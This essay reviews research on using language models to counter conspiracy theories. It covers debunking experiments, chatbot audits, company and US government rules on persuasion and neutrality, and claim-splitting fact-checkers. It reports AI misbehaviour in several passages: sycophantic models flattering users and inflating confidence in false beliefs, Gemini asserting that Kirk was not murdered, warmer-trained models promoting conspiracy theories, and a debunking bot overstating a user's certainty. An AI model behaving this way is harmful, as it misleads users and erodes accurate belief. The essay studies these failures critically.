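Theories about very recent events are harder to correct, because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, August 2026) reports two experiments on such theories. The first took place within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The analysis covers the 472 of 789 participants who suspected some kind of conspiracy. Some discussed their suspicions with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, some read a list of 15 sourced facts, and the rest debated cats and dogs with the model.

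Participants' belief in their own theory fell 7 points (0.38 standard deviations) more in the debunking conversations than in the control group, and 5.6 points more than among people who read the list. A second experiment, with 1,042 believers after the activist Charlie Kirk's murder in September 2025, produced almost the same result. These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 paper, but surprisingly large given how little the public knew, especially about the man who shot at Trump.

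With few facts available in the Trump experiment, the model used facts and reasoning in a smaller share of its sentences, 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, recommended credible sources and asked open questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicions. After Kirk's murder, when more information was available, it mostly went back to arguing from evidence. The conversations changed minds even when the model told people to wait for evidence instead of giving a firm verdict. But the experiments didn't vary these tactics at random, so they can't show which ones were responsible.

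Costello, Rabb and colleagues acknowledge that an unfolding event might involve a real conspiracy, and say one would hope that debunking would then fail, at least if evidence of the conspiracy were available, which it often isn't in the first days. Their model had instructions to lower belief, whatever the starting point. A week after the Watergate burglary in June 1972, a model with the same instructions would probably have lowered people's suspicions of the White House. Someone who was 90% sure would have been right but overconfident on the evidence then available, so lowering their confidence could have been an improvement. It might have done harm if they were only 20% sure.

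Firmness is also risky when the model's information is out of date. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the false claim that nobody had murdered Kirk. The researchers kept these conversations in their analysis, and excluding them made no real difference to the immediate effects. But a user who had just watched the news would have good reason to distrust everything else in the model's answers.

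The debunking conversations had inconsistent effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had had the conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden from most people. But the conversation in the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting at a church in Michigan. A large shift in belief also does not show that the model was right, since Costello and colleagues found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to.

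### DebunkBot outside the trials

The researchers also put their chatbot, DebunkBot, on a public website. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the data from its visitors and found that 61% ended up less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. This agrees with the trials in direction, but it is a weak replication. Most visitors left before finishing, and some were clearly joking. Those who stayed were far more educated than the public, and 68% called themselves some kind of Democrat. The website also had no control group, so we can't tell whether the conversation caused the 17% to become more certain.

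Dollman's own conversations with the bot are more relevant to partly true theories. In one, Dollman suggested with 55% confidence that ketogenic (very low-carbohydrate) diets have health benefits beyond cutting calories. The bot argued as if Dollman had said something ludicrous with complete confidence. Another conversation was about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still unresolved. The bot's hidden instructions described the user's belief as "epistemically fraught", whatever it was, and told the model to persuade the user to abandon it.

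Dollman instead proposes a "CalibrationBot", which would compare the user's confidence with the plausibility of the claim and argue towards the probability that the evidence supports. It would sometimes argue for more confidence, which DebunkBot's instructions don't allow. For example, someone who is only 30% sure that bots make most requests for web pages should become more confident. However, the proposal depends on the model's own probabilities being good.

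### How chatbots answered curious users

The experiments above used models with special instructions. To find out what answers ordinary users would get, FitzGerald and colleagues asked seven chatbot systems scripted questions in November 2024, in the voice of a "casually curious" person who had perhaps seen a meme or heard a politician repeat a theory. Five of their nine theories were long-established: chemtrails, the Kennedy assassination, September 11 as an inside job, Barack Obama's supposed birth in Kenya, and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. The other four, which were in the news at the time, were that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Trump had staged the attempt on his life, and that he or his allies had rigged the 2024 election.

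Researchers then coded each response for ten features, and a response could have several of them. Axel Bruns, a co-author, later sorted the features into three groups in *Auditing Chatbots' Responses to Conspiracist Questions* (2025).

| Group | Features of the response |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Describes the theory; avoids responding; stays non-committal; shows empathy |
| Constructive | Counters with factual statements; points to verified sources; disapproves of the question |
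| Problematic | Presents both sides as equal ("bothsidesing"); downplays the theory's severity; encourages further investigation of the theory |

Perplexity, an AI search engine, most consistently offered both facts and sources. Microsoft Copilot often gave facts without sources, while ChatGPT 3.5 did the reverse. Gemini 1.5 Flash often declined to answer political questions. Grok's Fun Mode did worst, joking about serious subjects and linking to sites that promote the September 11 theory. Leading questions, which assumed the theory was true, drew factual rebuttals slightly more often than neutral ones did (78% against 73%).

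The chatbots' responses also varied by topic. They rebutted theories about September 11, Obama's birth, chemtrails and the hurricane most consistently, and were less consistent in rebutting claims that Trump's shooting was staged or his election rigged. They expressed disapproval most often when the theory was racist, and were most noncommittal about Kennedy's assassination. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies had built their safeguards selectively, around racism and a few sensitive subjects. That is plausible, but the chatbots may also have been responding to differences in the evidence.

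Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test that repeatedly presented seven models with the same false statement. Depending on the model, they affirmed it in 0.08% to 12.3% of responses, and some switched back and forth. Holding firm against repetition is plainly desirable, since repetition isn't evidence.

### Would the audit penalise a good answer about Kennedy?

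Some claims about the Kennedy assassination are documented. The CIA did not tell the Warren Commission, the official inquiry, about its plots to kill Fidel Castro. In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that there had probably been a conspiracy, though it relied heavily on sound recordings that a scientific panel rejected three years later. Suppose a user asks "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" and an assistant replies:

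"There is no good evidence that the CIA killed President Kennedy. The Warren Commission found that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. The CIA did hide its plots against Castro from the commission. A House committee later thought a conspiracy was likely, but scientists rejected the committee's main evidence."

Under the audit's coding, this reply would get credit for countering the theory with facts and, if it linked to the reports, for using verified sources. It probably wouldn't count as bothsidesing, because it doesn't treat the two positions as equal. But that depends on the coder. FitzGerald and colleagues object to a ChatGPT response partly because it mentioned the CIA before Oswald, even though it then said there was no concrete evidence against the agency. The user may well have asked about the CIA, in which case starting there would answer the question.

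The reply would be more likely to lose marks for "downplaying severity". The researchers apply this code when a chatbot doesn't treat a theory as harmful, or as a conspiracy theory at all, and they applied it to a response that implied there were "more truths" to uncover about Kennedy's death. An accurate account of what the CIA withheld implies much the same thing. An answer that grants a documented claim doesn't automatically lose marks, but it gains none for doing so and runs some risk of losing them. A reply that falsely said the CIA had told the Warren Commission everything would receive none of the problematic codes.

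This follows from how the researchers chose their theories. Bruns writes that none of the nine is "based in fact", and a codebook that rewards rebuttal is reasonable for a theory with no truth in it. But it is a poor fit for the Kennedy assassination, about which FitzGerald and colleagues themselves acknowledge open questions. Training a model to do well on this audit could lead it to deny true claims about the CIA.

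### What happens to belief in the true parts

The debunking experiments have a similar limitation, because they measured belief in a theory with a single rating. Suppose two people are each 80% sure that "the government has replaced most people online with bots", and each drops to 60% after a conversation. One still accepts that bots make most requests for web pages but has started to doubt the plot. The other has decided that the bot figures are invented too. The experiment would count both as equally successful, although the second person has lost a true belief.

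An abandoned part of the 2024 experiment illustrates how hard it is to separate the claims. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each person's theory, to see whether participants would sign. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition for more government transparency about aliens. The researchers dropped the measure because independent raters judged that only about half of the petitions they checked opposed the theory. Dropping it was sensible for their purpose, but a person can want UFO records released without believing in aliens.

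There is also some evidence that corrections are less persuasive when they concede something. FitzGerald and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Nathan Walter and others, which found that fact-checks work better when they assess a whole claim than when they assess part of one. If so, granting the documented part of the dead internet theory could make an assistant's correction less persuasive. But an assistant that hides a true claim to make its correction more persuasive is no longer trying to leave the user with accurate beliefs.

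The best evidence that corrections can damage true beliefs comes from Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

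In the United States, fact-checks that focused on the person or outlet making a false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. Hoes and colleagues point out that people encounter far more true information than false. If the same effects applied to everything a person read, the fact-checks would do more harm than good for anyone who saw more than about three true claims for every false one. Most of the other interventions in the United States and Poland also made people more sceptical of true statements, while those in Hong Kong had no significant effect.

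Defenders of correction have several replies, some of them based on the same data. All the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the American participants again a week later. Both kinds of fact-check improved Americans' ability to tell true statements from false ones, but the news tips and the coverage of misinformation did not. In Poland, no intervention improved this ability, and one kind of news coverage made it worse. None of the strategies changed people's trust in institutions much. The researchers also disclosed funding from Meta in an *Author Correction* (2024). This is relevant because platforms have a commercial interest in how much fact-checking the public expects, though it doesn't point to any error in the results.

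The most important reply is that a general warning about falsehoods on social media differs from a conversation about the evidence for one claim. The warning gives people a reason to doubt everything but no way to decide what to keep believing. A tailored conversation could do better, and belief did not fall among the 26 or so people who named true conspiracies, which is at least consistent with that. But tailored conversations also produce longer-lasting changes, so if they do weaken true beliefs, the damage may not fade in a week. These experiments can't settle the question because none of them asked people to rate a theory's documented and speculative claims separately before and after a correction.

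## The case for leaving the verdict to the user

An assistant that can durably change people's minds can do harm as well as good, because it will sometimes be wrong about a theory. Some people would rather it did not try to persuade users, and instead laid out the evidence and the main interpretations, explained how well the evidence supports each one, and let the user decide. If someone asked about the dead internet theory, it would report the bot figures and explain that nobody has produced evidence of a plot, but it would not press the user to agree.

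One reason to leave the verdict to the user is the scale of an assistant's influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, points out that Claude talks with a large number of people at once, so nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It raises the concern that people's views could become too similar and that people could become too dependent on AI. The nudging would also happen in private conversations, where nobody else is present to object.

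The other reason is that people are entitled to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT's models, describes forming opinions as "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". OpenAI adds that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

This second argument is stronger for values than for facts, since few people's identity depends on how many page requests come from bots. OpenAI similarly says its models should answer "Is the Earth flat?" from the evidence, but generally shouldn't take a stance on whether euthanasia should be legal. The dead internet theory raises both kinds of question. An assistant has no special authority on whether Meta was right to put AI characters among its human users, because that is a question about values. But the claim that the government replaced most people online with bots is a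 factual one. Users are entitled to make up their own minds about it, and an assistant can still tell them that the evidence is against it.

Relying on someone else's judgment also doesn't always reduce a person's autonomy. Askell and colleagues compare a trustworthy AI to a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can sensibly rely on without checking every claim, provided their trust depends on how reliable the source is.

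### The rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government

OpenAI used to ask its assistant to defer to users more than it does now. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) had a section called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The assistant was supposed to "inform, not influence". If the facts clashed with that aim, the assistant should still present them, but acknowledge that the user could believe whatever they wanted.

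By October 2025, OpenAI had replaced that section with rules under the heading "Seek the truth together". The assistant must still not steer the user to serve its own agenda. But OpenAI now counts concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to engage with controversial topics as forms of steering. It argues that refusing to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". The near-identical refusals that FitzGerald and colleagues got from Google's Gemini would have broken this rule if it had applied to Google.

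The same version of the Spec limits how neutral the assistant should be. It should describe significant views fairly but "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing perspective, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". It may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it should not "offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user" unless the user asks for an argument. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", OpenAI treats a refusal to argue as a violation.

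OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026. One change listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Questions about partly true theories often contain such a premise, as in "Why did the government replace everyone with bots?"

In Anthropic's rules for Claude, Askell and colleagues want it to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views and respect the user's right to reach their own conclusions. They add that Claude may still share its views and say that some things are false. They also condemn "epistemic cowardice", which is giving deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy or placate people. An assistant that replied only "There are many perspectives on the dead internet theory" would be guilty of this.

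The US government has also set rules for the large language models its agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue a memo in December. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, forbids manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes an exception to the second principle that lets developers build in a partisan judgment if the user prompts it or can readily see it.

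Agencies have begun to put the memo into practice. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the principles to its own purchases. In June, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that includes a framework for the same principles, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. The clause would also apply to model developers who have no direct contract with the government. These measures don't govern what a chatbot tells the public, but they could affect it, because a company may not want to train a separate model for the government.

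| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | US federal principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the assistant call a claim unsupported? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that is the truthful answer |
| May it argue for that conclusion? | By default, only if the user asks | Yes, with evidence and honest reasoning, but it should be wary of promoting its own views | Not covered, unless the argument serves an ideology |
| May it avoid a subject because it is controversial? | No | It may not give deliberately vague answers | Not covered |
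| How should it treat uncertainty? | Express it when it would affect what the user does | Express as much confidence as the evidence warrants | Acknowledge it where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory |

### One theory under three sets of rules

If a user asks "Is the dead internet theory real?", all three sets of rules lead to much the same answer, which neither flatly debunks the theory nor uncritically agrees with it. The answers differ later in the conversation.

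Suppose the user replies, "I've seen those numbers, and I still think the government did it." Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant can explain again that no evidence supports the plot, but it shouldn't try to change the user's mind. Anthropic's rules let it keep arguing, for example by pointing out that the traffic figures don't fit a takeover in 2016. If the user then says "Go on, convince me", both companies want the assistant to make its case.

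Informing people is hard to separate from persuading them, however. In the *Just the facts* experiment, belief in conspiracy theories fell even when the model only offered factual information. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that "presenting information alone may influence the user". A ban on persuasion can stop an assistant from nagging or using emotional pressure, but it can't stop a good answer from changing someone's mind, and there is no reason it should.

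The companies also differ on what the assistant should volunteer. Suppose the user asks only whether the US military has ever run fake accounts. The answer is yes, but that doesn't mean the military runs most accounts. OpenAI tells its models not to deliberately withhold anything that would materially change the user's understanding, which it calls "lying by omission". Askell and colleagues describe a weak duty to volunteer information and a stronger one not to create false impressions, including through selective emphasis. If the user has been building a case for the plot, both rules favour mentioning the limits of the evidence. If the user is writing a history essay about the Pentagon, a simple yes with the details may be enough.

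OpenAI's phrase "acceptance and evidential support" causes a different difficulty, because the two can diverge. Many news outlets, for instance, repeated the mistaken claim that bots first overtook people in June 2026, and an assistant that gave weight to acceptance might repeat it too. Anthropic's rule gives clearer guidance here because it refers only to evidence and sound reasoning, even where official bodies disagree. OpenAI's other rules on accuracy should lead to the same answer, but a model would have to detect the conflict first.

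An assistant on a federal contract could arguably satisfy both OMB principles by declining to discuss the theory, since it would have said nothing false. But that would not help a user who wanted to know whether the bot figures were real.

A published rule is also only a statement of what a company wants. Askell and colleagues admit that Claude's behaviour might not always match their document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how closely its models follow the Spec.

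### Epistemic respect in practice

An assistant can follow all these rules and still talk down to people. Epistemic respect means treating the user as someone able to weigh evidence. In practice, the assistant acknowledges what the user believes before assessing it, gives reasons and sources that the user can check, and doesn't mock or diagnose them. Suppose a user writes, "I'm sure the internet is mostly bots now, and I sort of suspect the government is behind it." A respectful reply might be:

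"You're sure about the bots and less sure about the government. Cloudflare's figures support you on requests for web pages, though people still seem to write most of the pages. I don't know of any good evidence that the government is behind it, and there is some evidence against it."

The first sentence matters because it records how confident the user is in each claim. Dollman's conversation about ketogenic diets went wrong when DebunkBot treated a belief held with 55% confidence as a certainty. An assistant that misjudges the user's position will argue against something the user never said.

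The reply also answers before it asks a question. A user who gets a question instead of an answer may feel the assistant is stalling, even though it is useful to find out which version of a theory they mean. OpenAI advises its models to ask first only when a wrong guess would be costly or the request is too ambiguous to attempt. Otherwise they should state an assumption and answer. When someone asks about colleges in Rochester, for instance, the assistant should list those in New York and mention that it can switch to another Rochester. The dead internet theory has two common versions, and an assistant can cover both in a couple of sentences.

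Supporters of firm correction may object to the gentle tone. Bruns classed disapproval of the question as a constructive feature of chatbot responses, whereas OpenAI tells its models to avoid blanket condemnation. Disapproval is easier to justify for a racist theory such as the "Great Replacement" than for a question about bots, where it insults someone who may be half right and gives them no information.

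An assistant that avoids diagnosing users should still respond to signs that someone is unwell. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. The recommended reply acknowledges that the user has noticed what seems like a strong link, mentions coincidence, and asks whether the newscasters ever failed to match their thoughts. It neither agrees nor tells the user they are ill. If the user adds that the experience is becoming stressful, OpenAI marks the same reply down for missing the distress and prefers one that says stress can produce such experiences and suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust. An interest in the dead internet theory is not a symptom, so an assistant should respond to signs of distress rather than to how strange the theory sounds.

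Respecting users also limits how an assistant may persuade them. Askell and colleagues suggest that if a person would be upset to learn how a model was trying to influence them, the model may be manipulating them.

### Models that correct a belief instead of acknowledging it

Language models have often failed to acknowledge that a user holds a belief when that belief is false. In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on a benchmark called KaBLE, which includes statements of the form "I believe that X" followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true claims but only 64.4% of false ones. Models did much better when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary. They could therefore tell a belief from a fact, but often didn't when the user was wrong. OpenAI retired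 GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so its score does not describe what users get now.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested whether the failure depended on the word "believe". They gave ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 1,000 statements from KaBLE, half true and half false, and presented each statement with 18 different expressions of belief or doubt. The gap below is accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones, averaged over the ten models.

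| The user's words | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that…" | +50 |
| "I am certain that…" | +49 |
| "I believe that…" | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that…" | −14 |

The number for "seriously doubt" is negative because the models did worse with that phrase when the claim was true, which is when the user's doubt was mistaken. So in every row of the table, the models were less likely to acknowledge the user's attitude when it conflicted with the facts. If a user wrote "I seriously doubt that bots make most page requests", a model might reply that the user doesn't doubt it.

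Users' stated confidence also affected the models' accuracy. When users said they were 0% to 80% confident, the five largest models were right at least 73% of the time on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims barely changed. If assistants behave the same way in ordinary conversation, the people who are surest of a false theory will be the least likely to feel understood by the assistant.

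Nguyen and Salim attribute the failure to "task confusion", in which models check whether a claim is true when asked whether the user believes it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of responses mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, those responses were right only 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. That alone doesn't prove that fact-checking caused the errors, since some prompts might encourage both. The researchers therefore tested instructions that forbade or required fact-checking. With verbs such as "believe" and "think", forbidding it raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

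They also reduced how much one model, Llama 3.1 8B, attended to the claim while generating its answer. Its accuracy in acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. This suggests the two abilities are at least partly separate. The effects in the other nine models were smaller, mixed or absent.

An assistant shouldn't adopt the instruction that worked best, because a user who asks about a theory usually wants to know whether it is true. Nguyen and Salim warn that this instruction could suppress legitimate corrections. Telling the model to state the user's belief first and then check it would be more suitable, but they did not test that instruction. Their test is also artificial, since people rarely ask a chatbot what they believe. They tried only single questions and did not include closed frontier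 models (the most capable commercial systems). The results show a tendency that developers should look for, but they don't measure how often today's assistants ignore what users tell them.

### When neutrality becomes false balance

Critics of this view argue that an assistant that leaves the verdict to the user will present weak claims as strong ones. This would be false balance, which means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. For example, if the assistant wrote one paragraph for the government plot and one against, then asked the user which was more convincing, the user would reasonably assume that the question was open.

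Stating the weight of evidence may not fully solve the problem. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler reported experiments in which participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Reading the comments made participants worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one, even though they had the full count. It also made them perceive less agreement among the experts overall.

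OpenAI says the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its support. Koehler's results suggest that a claim with almost no evidence should get a sentence rather than an equal share of the reply. This works well for the dead internet theory, where the assistant can write mostly about bots and AI-written text and deal with the supposed plot briefly. But if the user asked specifically about the plot, a single sentence would look evasive, so the assistant needs to spend most of its answer explaining why the plot is unlikely. That is close to what a supporter of firm correction would do.

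This reply also gives up some of the neutrality that made the view attractive. To decide how much space each claim deserves, the assistant has to judge how well the evidence supports it. It might as well state that judgment, because a user can question a stated judgment more easily than one implied only by paragraph length. OpenAI's own ranking of outcomes supports this, placing a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, and both above no answer. An assistant that has good grounds for thinking the plot very unlikely, but tells the user only that opinions differ, gives a worse answer than it could.

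Leaving the verdict open is more defensible when the evidence is divided. For the origin of COVID-19, two well-argued paragraphs, one for each side, could accurately describe what people know. Similarly, under the federal principle on uncertainty, models should acknowledge uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A theory with many supporters but no evidence doesn't meet that condition.

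### When deference becomes uncritical agreement

An assistant that defers to its users may also end up telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and later acknowledged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

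In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed political topics with chatbots. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the challenging ones were highly biased. This is a serious problem for leaving the verdict to the user, because people can't correct for a bias they don't notice.

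Rathje and colleagues also found that the one-sided facts in sycophantic responses drove the change in attitudes, whereas the validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders of epistemic respect, because it suggests that an assistant can acknowledge a belief warmly without strengthening it, provided that the facts it presents are not one-sided.

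Training a model to be both respectful and accurate may be harder. In another 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to give warmer and more empathetic responses. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They promoted conspiracy theories and gave wrong factual answers more often. They were also more likely to validate a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. A developer who wants a respectful assistant therefore has to check its accuracy again after changing its tone.

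OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question or which side they take. A developer can test this by asking about the dead internet theory once as a believer and once as a sceptic, then comparing the facts in the two replies. The rule is good, but testing single questions will miss cases where the assistant gradually comes to agree with the user over a conversation.

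This can happen even if the assistant never states a falsehood. Suppose a user starts by giving the government plot a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, and then asks about Russian bot farms, the Pentagon's vaccine campaign, Meta's AI profiles, and so on. Suppose also that each answer gives a fact that is twice as likely to be true if the plot is real. Each answer should then double the user's odds, which reach 32 to 49, or about 40%, after five answers. Five equally strong facts on the other side would bring the chance back to 2%, but the user never asked about them.

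Two studies from 2026 suggest this is a real danger. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers, with help from an AI that supplied examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the user's current guess, and it suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as a chatbot told to be sycophantic. People who received random examples that fitted the rule discovered it about five times as often. A number puzzle is much simpler than a political theory, but it has a known right answer, so the researchers could tell that people were becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

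Kartik Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a perfectly rational user to study longer conversations. They found that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even this user to become very confident in a false belief. The problem remained when the chatbot was limited to true statements, because it could still choose which truths to mention. It also remained when the user was warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Real people may be more stubborn than the simulated user, or may end the conversation sooner, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

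An assistant can interrupt the process without taking the verdict away from the user. Suppose someone asks about bot farms and the Pentagon, and then asks whether the government is behind the whole internet. The assistant can mention facts that haven't come up yet, such as how small those operations were compared with the internet. It can also say directly that the earlier answers, although true, don't add up to a plot.

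## The case for judging each claim separately

An assistant must judge an alleged plot separately from a series of true answers before it can tell a user that those answers don't add up to a plot. An assistant that uses decomposition does this routinely. It splits a theory into separate claims, judges each on its own evidence, and then says what follows for the theory as a whole. It states its verdicts openly and has no reason to prefer "false" to "true".

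Partly true theories are fairly common. *Just the facts*, a study of conspiracy beliefs, used an AI model with web search to grade the theories of 1,290 participants. The model rated 70% false or mostly false, 19% mixed, 8% plausible and 3% too vague to check. It graded only the central conspiratorial claim, not the background premises, so some of the theories it rated false probably also rest on something true. The mix may differ among ordinary questions to chatbots.

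### How to take a theory apart

The procedure has six steps.

1. Settle which version of the theory the user means. The dead internet theory can mean that bots are everywhere or that the US government put them there. Vague theories also get vaguer answers: in *Just the facts*, specific factual claims made up a smaller share of the conversation, by 13 percentage points, when the theory was too vague to check than when it was false.

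2. List the claims the theory makes, keeping any date, place or quantity that belongs to them. "Bots make most requests for web pages" and "bots make most internet traffic" are different claims, and only the first is documented.

3. Separate what happened from who caused it and why. *VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a system for catching errors in AI-written text, uses the example of a company that acquired two startups as part of its expansion into healthcare. The purchases are one claim and their purpose is another, and a public filing might settle the first without settling the second. In the dead internet theory, the growth in bots, the government's responsibility for it and the aim of controlling people are likewise separate claims.

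4. Find the best evidence for each claim and the best rival explanation of that evidence. The main rival to a government plot is money. AI companies want text to train on, and fraudsters want clicks and passwords.

5. Give each claim a confidence, and allow "unresolved" as an answer. After the Trump and Kirk shootings, Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave their models a list that sorted statements into confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions, such as the gunman's motive.

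6. Judge the whole theory, including the links between its claims. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on claim-splitting software, has an example sentence in which a prime minister announces a stimulus and unemployment falls to 3.8%. Both halves could be true even if the stimulus did nothing for unemployment, but many readers will assume that it did. The link therefore needs its own place on the list. In the dead internet theory, the link is that government operations account for the rise in bots. Both the operations and the rise are real, but nobody has shown that one caused the other.

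### What automated fact-checkers have learned about splitting

Computer scientists have built fact-checking software around the same idea. A typical system breaks a text into short statements, searches for evidence on each, labels each as supported or not, and combines the labels. This method can show where a text goes wrong. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that, on its collection of real claims involving numbers, splitting helped most with claims that were partly correct.

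False rumours often consist largely of claims that nobody has refuted. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 Twitter rumours posted during breaking news into 1,169 smaller claims, or about three per rumour. About 20% of the rumours were false (roughly 81), but only 8% of the smaller claims were (roughly 97). Even if every false claim came from a false rumour, that is little more than one per false rumour. Many of the other claims were unverified, though, so they can't all be counted as true.

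Splitting a theory into separate claims doesn't reliably make a language model more accurate. Akhter and colleagues asked one model, Qwen3-14B, to judge whole rumours and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.56 without splitting and 0.63 when they gave it each part with a human verdict and the evidence relevant to that part. When they instead repeated all the evidence after every part, the score barely rose above 0.56. On a larger collection of claims, with repeated evidence and no human verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. An assistant should therefore look for evidence on each claim. If it checks every part of the dead internet theory against one article headlined "the theory was right", all its verdicts depend on that article.

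They also found that a cautious mistake about a part did less damage than a confident one. A second model labelled 35% of the parts "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen, and it was worse at judging the parts. Yet the final verdicts based on its labels were nearly as accurate, as long as each part had its own evidence. The second model's results varied a lot between runs, and it missed almost all of the false parts, so an assistant shouldn't use "unresolved" to avoid saying that something is wrong.

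Splitting too finely causes other errors. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared several ways of splitting text with several fact-checking models. When claims from Wikipedia were split into about four parts each, a weak checker's accuracy rose from 55% to 57%, but a stronger checker's fell from 80% to 71%. The researchers traced such losses to missing context, ambiguous wording, redundant fragments and changes of meaning. In one test, they had a model look for these errors and redo the split, which raised accuracy from 58% to 67%, slightly above the 65% reached without splitting.

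Splitting a text into a moderate number of parts seems to work best. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a model that produced about eight parts per text. Its splits led to more accurate verdicts than those of a method that produced about 23 parts and another that produced fewer than two. The number of parts may not be the whole reason, because the methods differed in other ways. In particular, the model had to identify any causal or temporal relation in a sentence before splitting it, a sensible precaution for theories that are mostly about causes.

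Context is the hardest thing to preserve when splitting a statement into claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of France's population, which was 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. If software shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a checker may compare it with a figure for another year or a larger territory. If the software treats the full statement as one claim, a wrong date makes the whole claim false. Their system keeps the qualifiers attached to the core fact but marks errors in the fact and each qualifier separately.

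But an assistant can't attach every qualifier to every number. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a useful test, which treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. If an assistant reports that bots made more than half of requests for web pages in June 2026, it has to keep "web pages", because bots make only a minority of all requests. It can usually drop "June", because the claim would also have been true in other months.

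Splitting a theory into separate claims may change its meaning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion under which splitting a claim preserves truth. An assistant therefore has to compare the parts with the original theory and check whether a believer would recognise them.

Most of these experiments used small or outdated models. Stronger checkers gained less from splitting, so today's best assistants may not need to split a theory to reach the right verdict. The better reason to split it is that users need to know which parts to keep believing, and they can't learn that from a single label.

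### The arithmetic of joint claims

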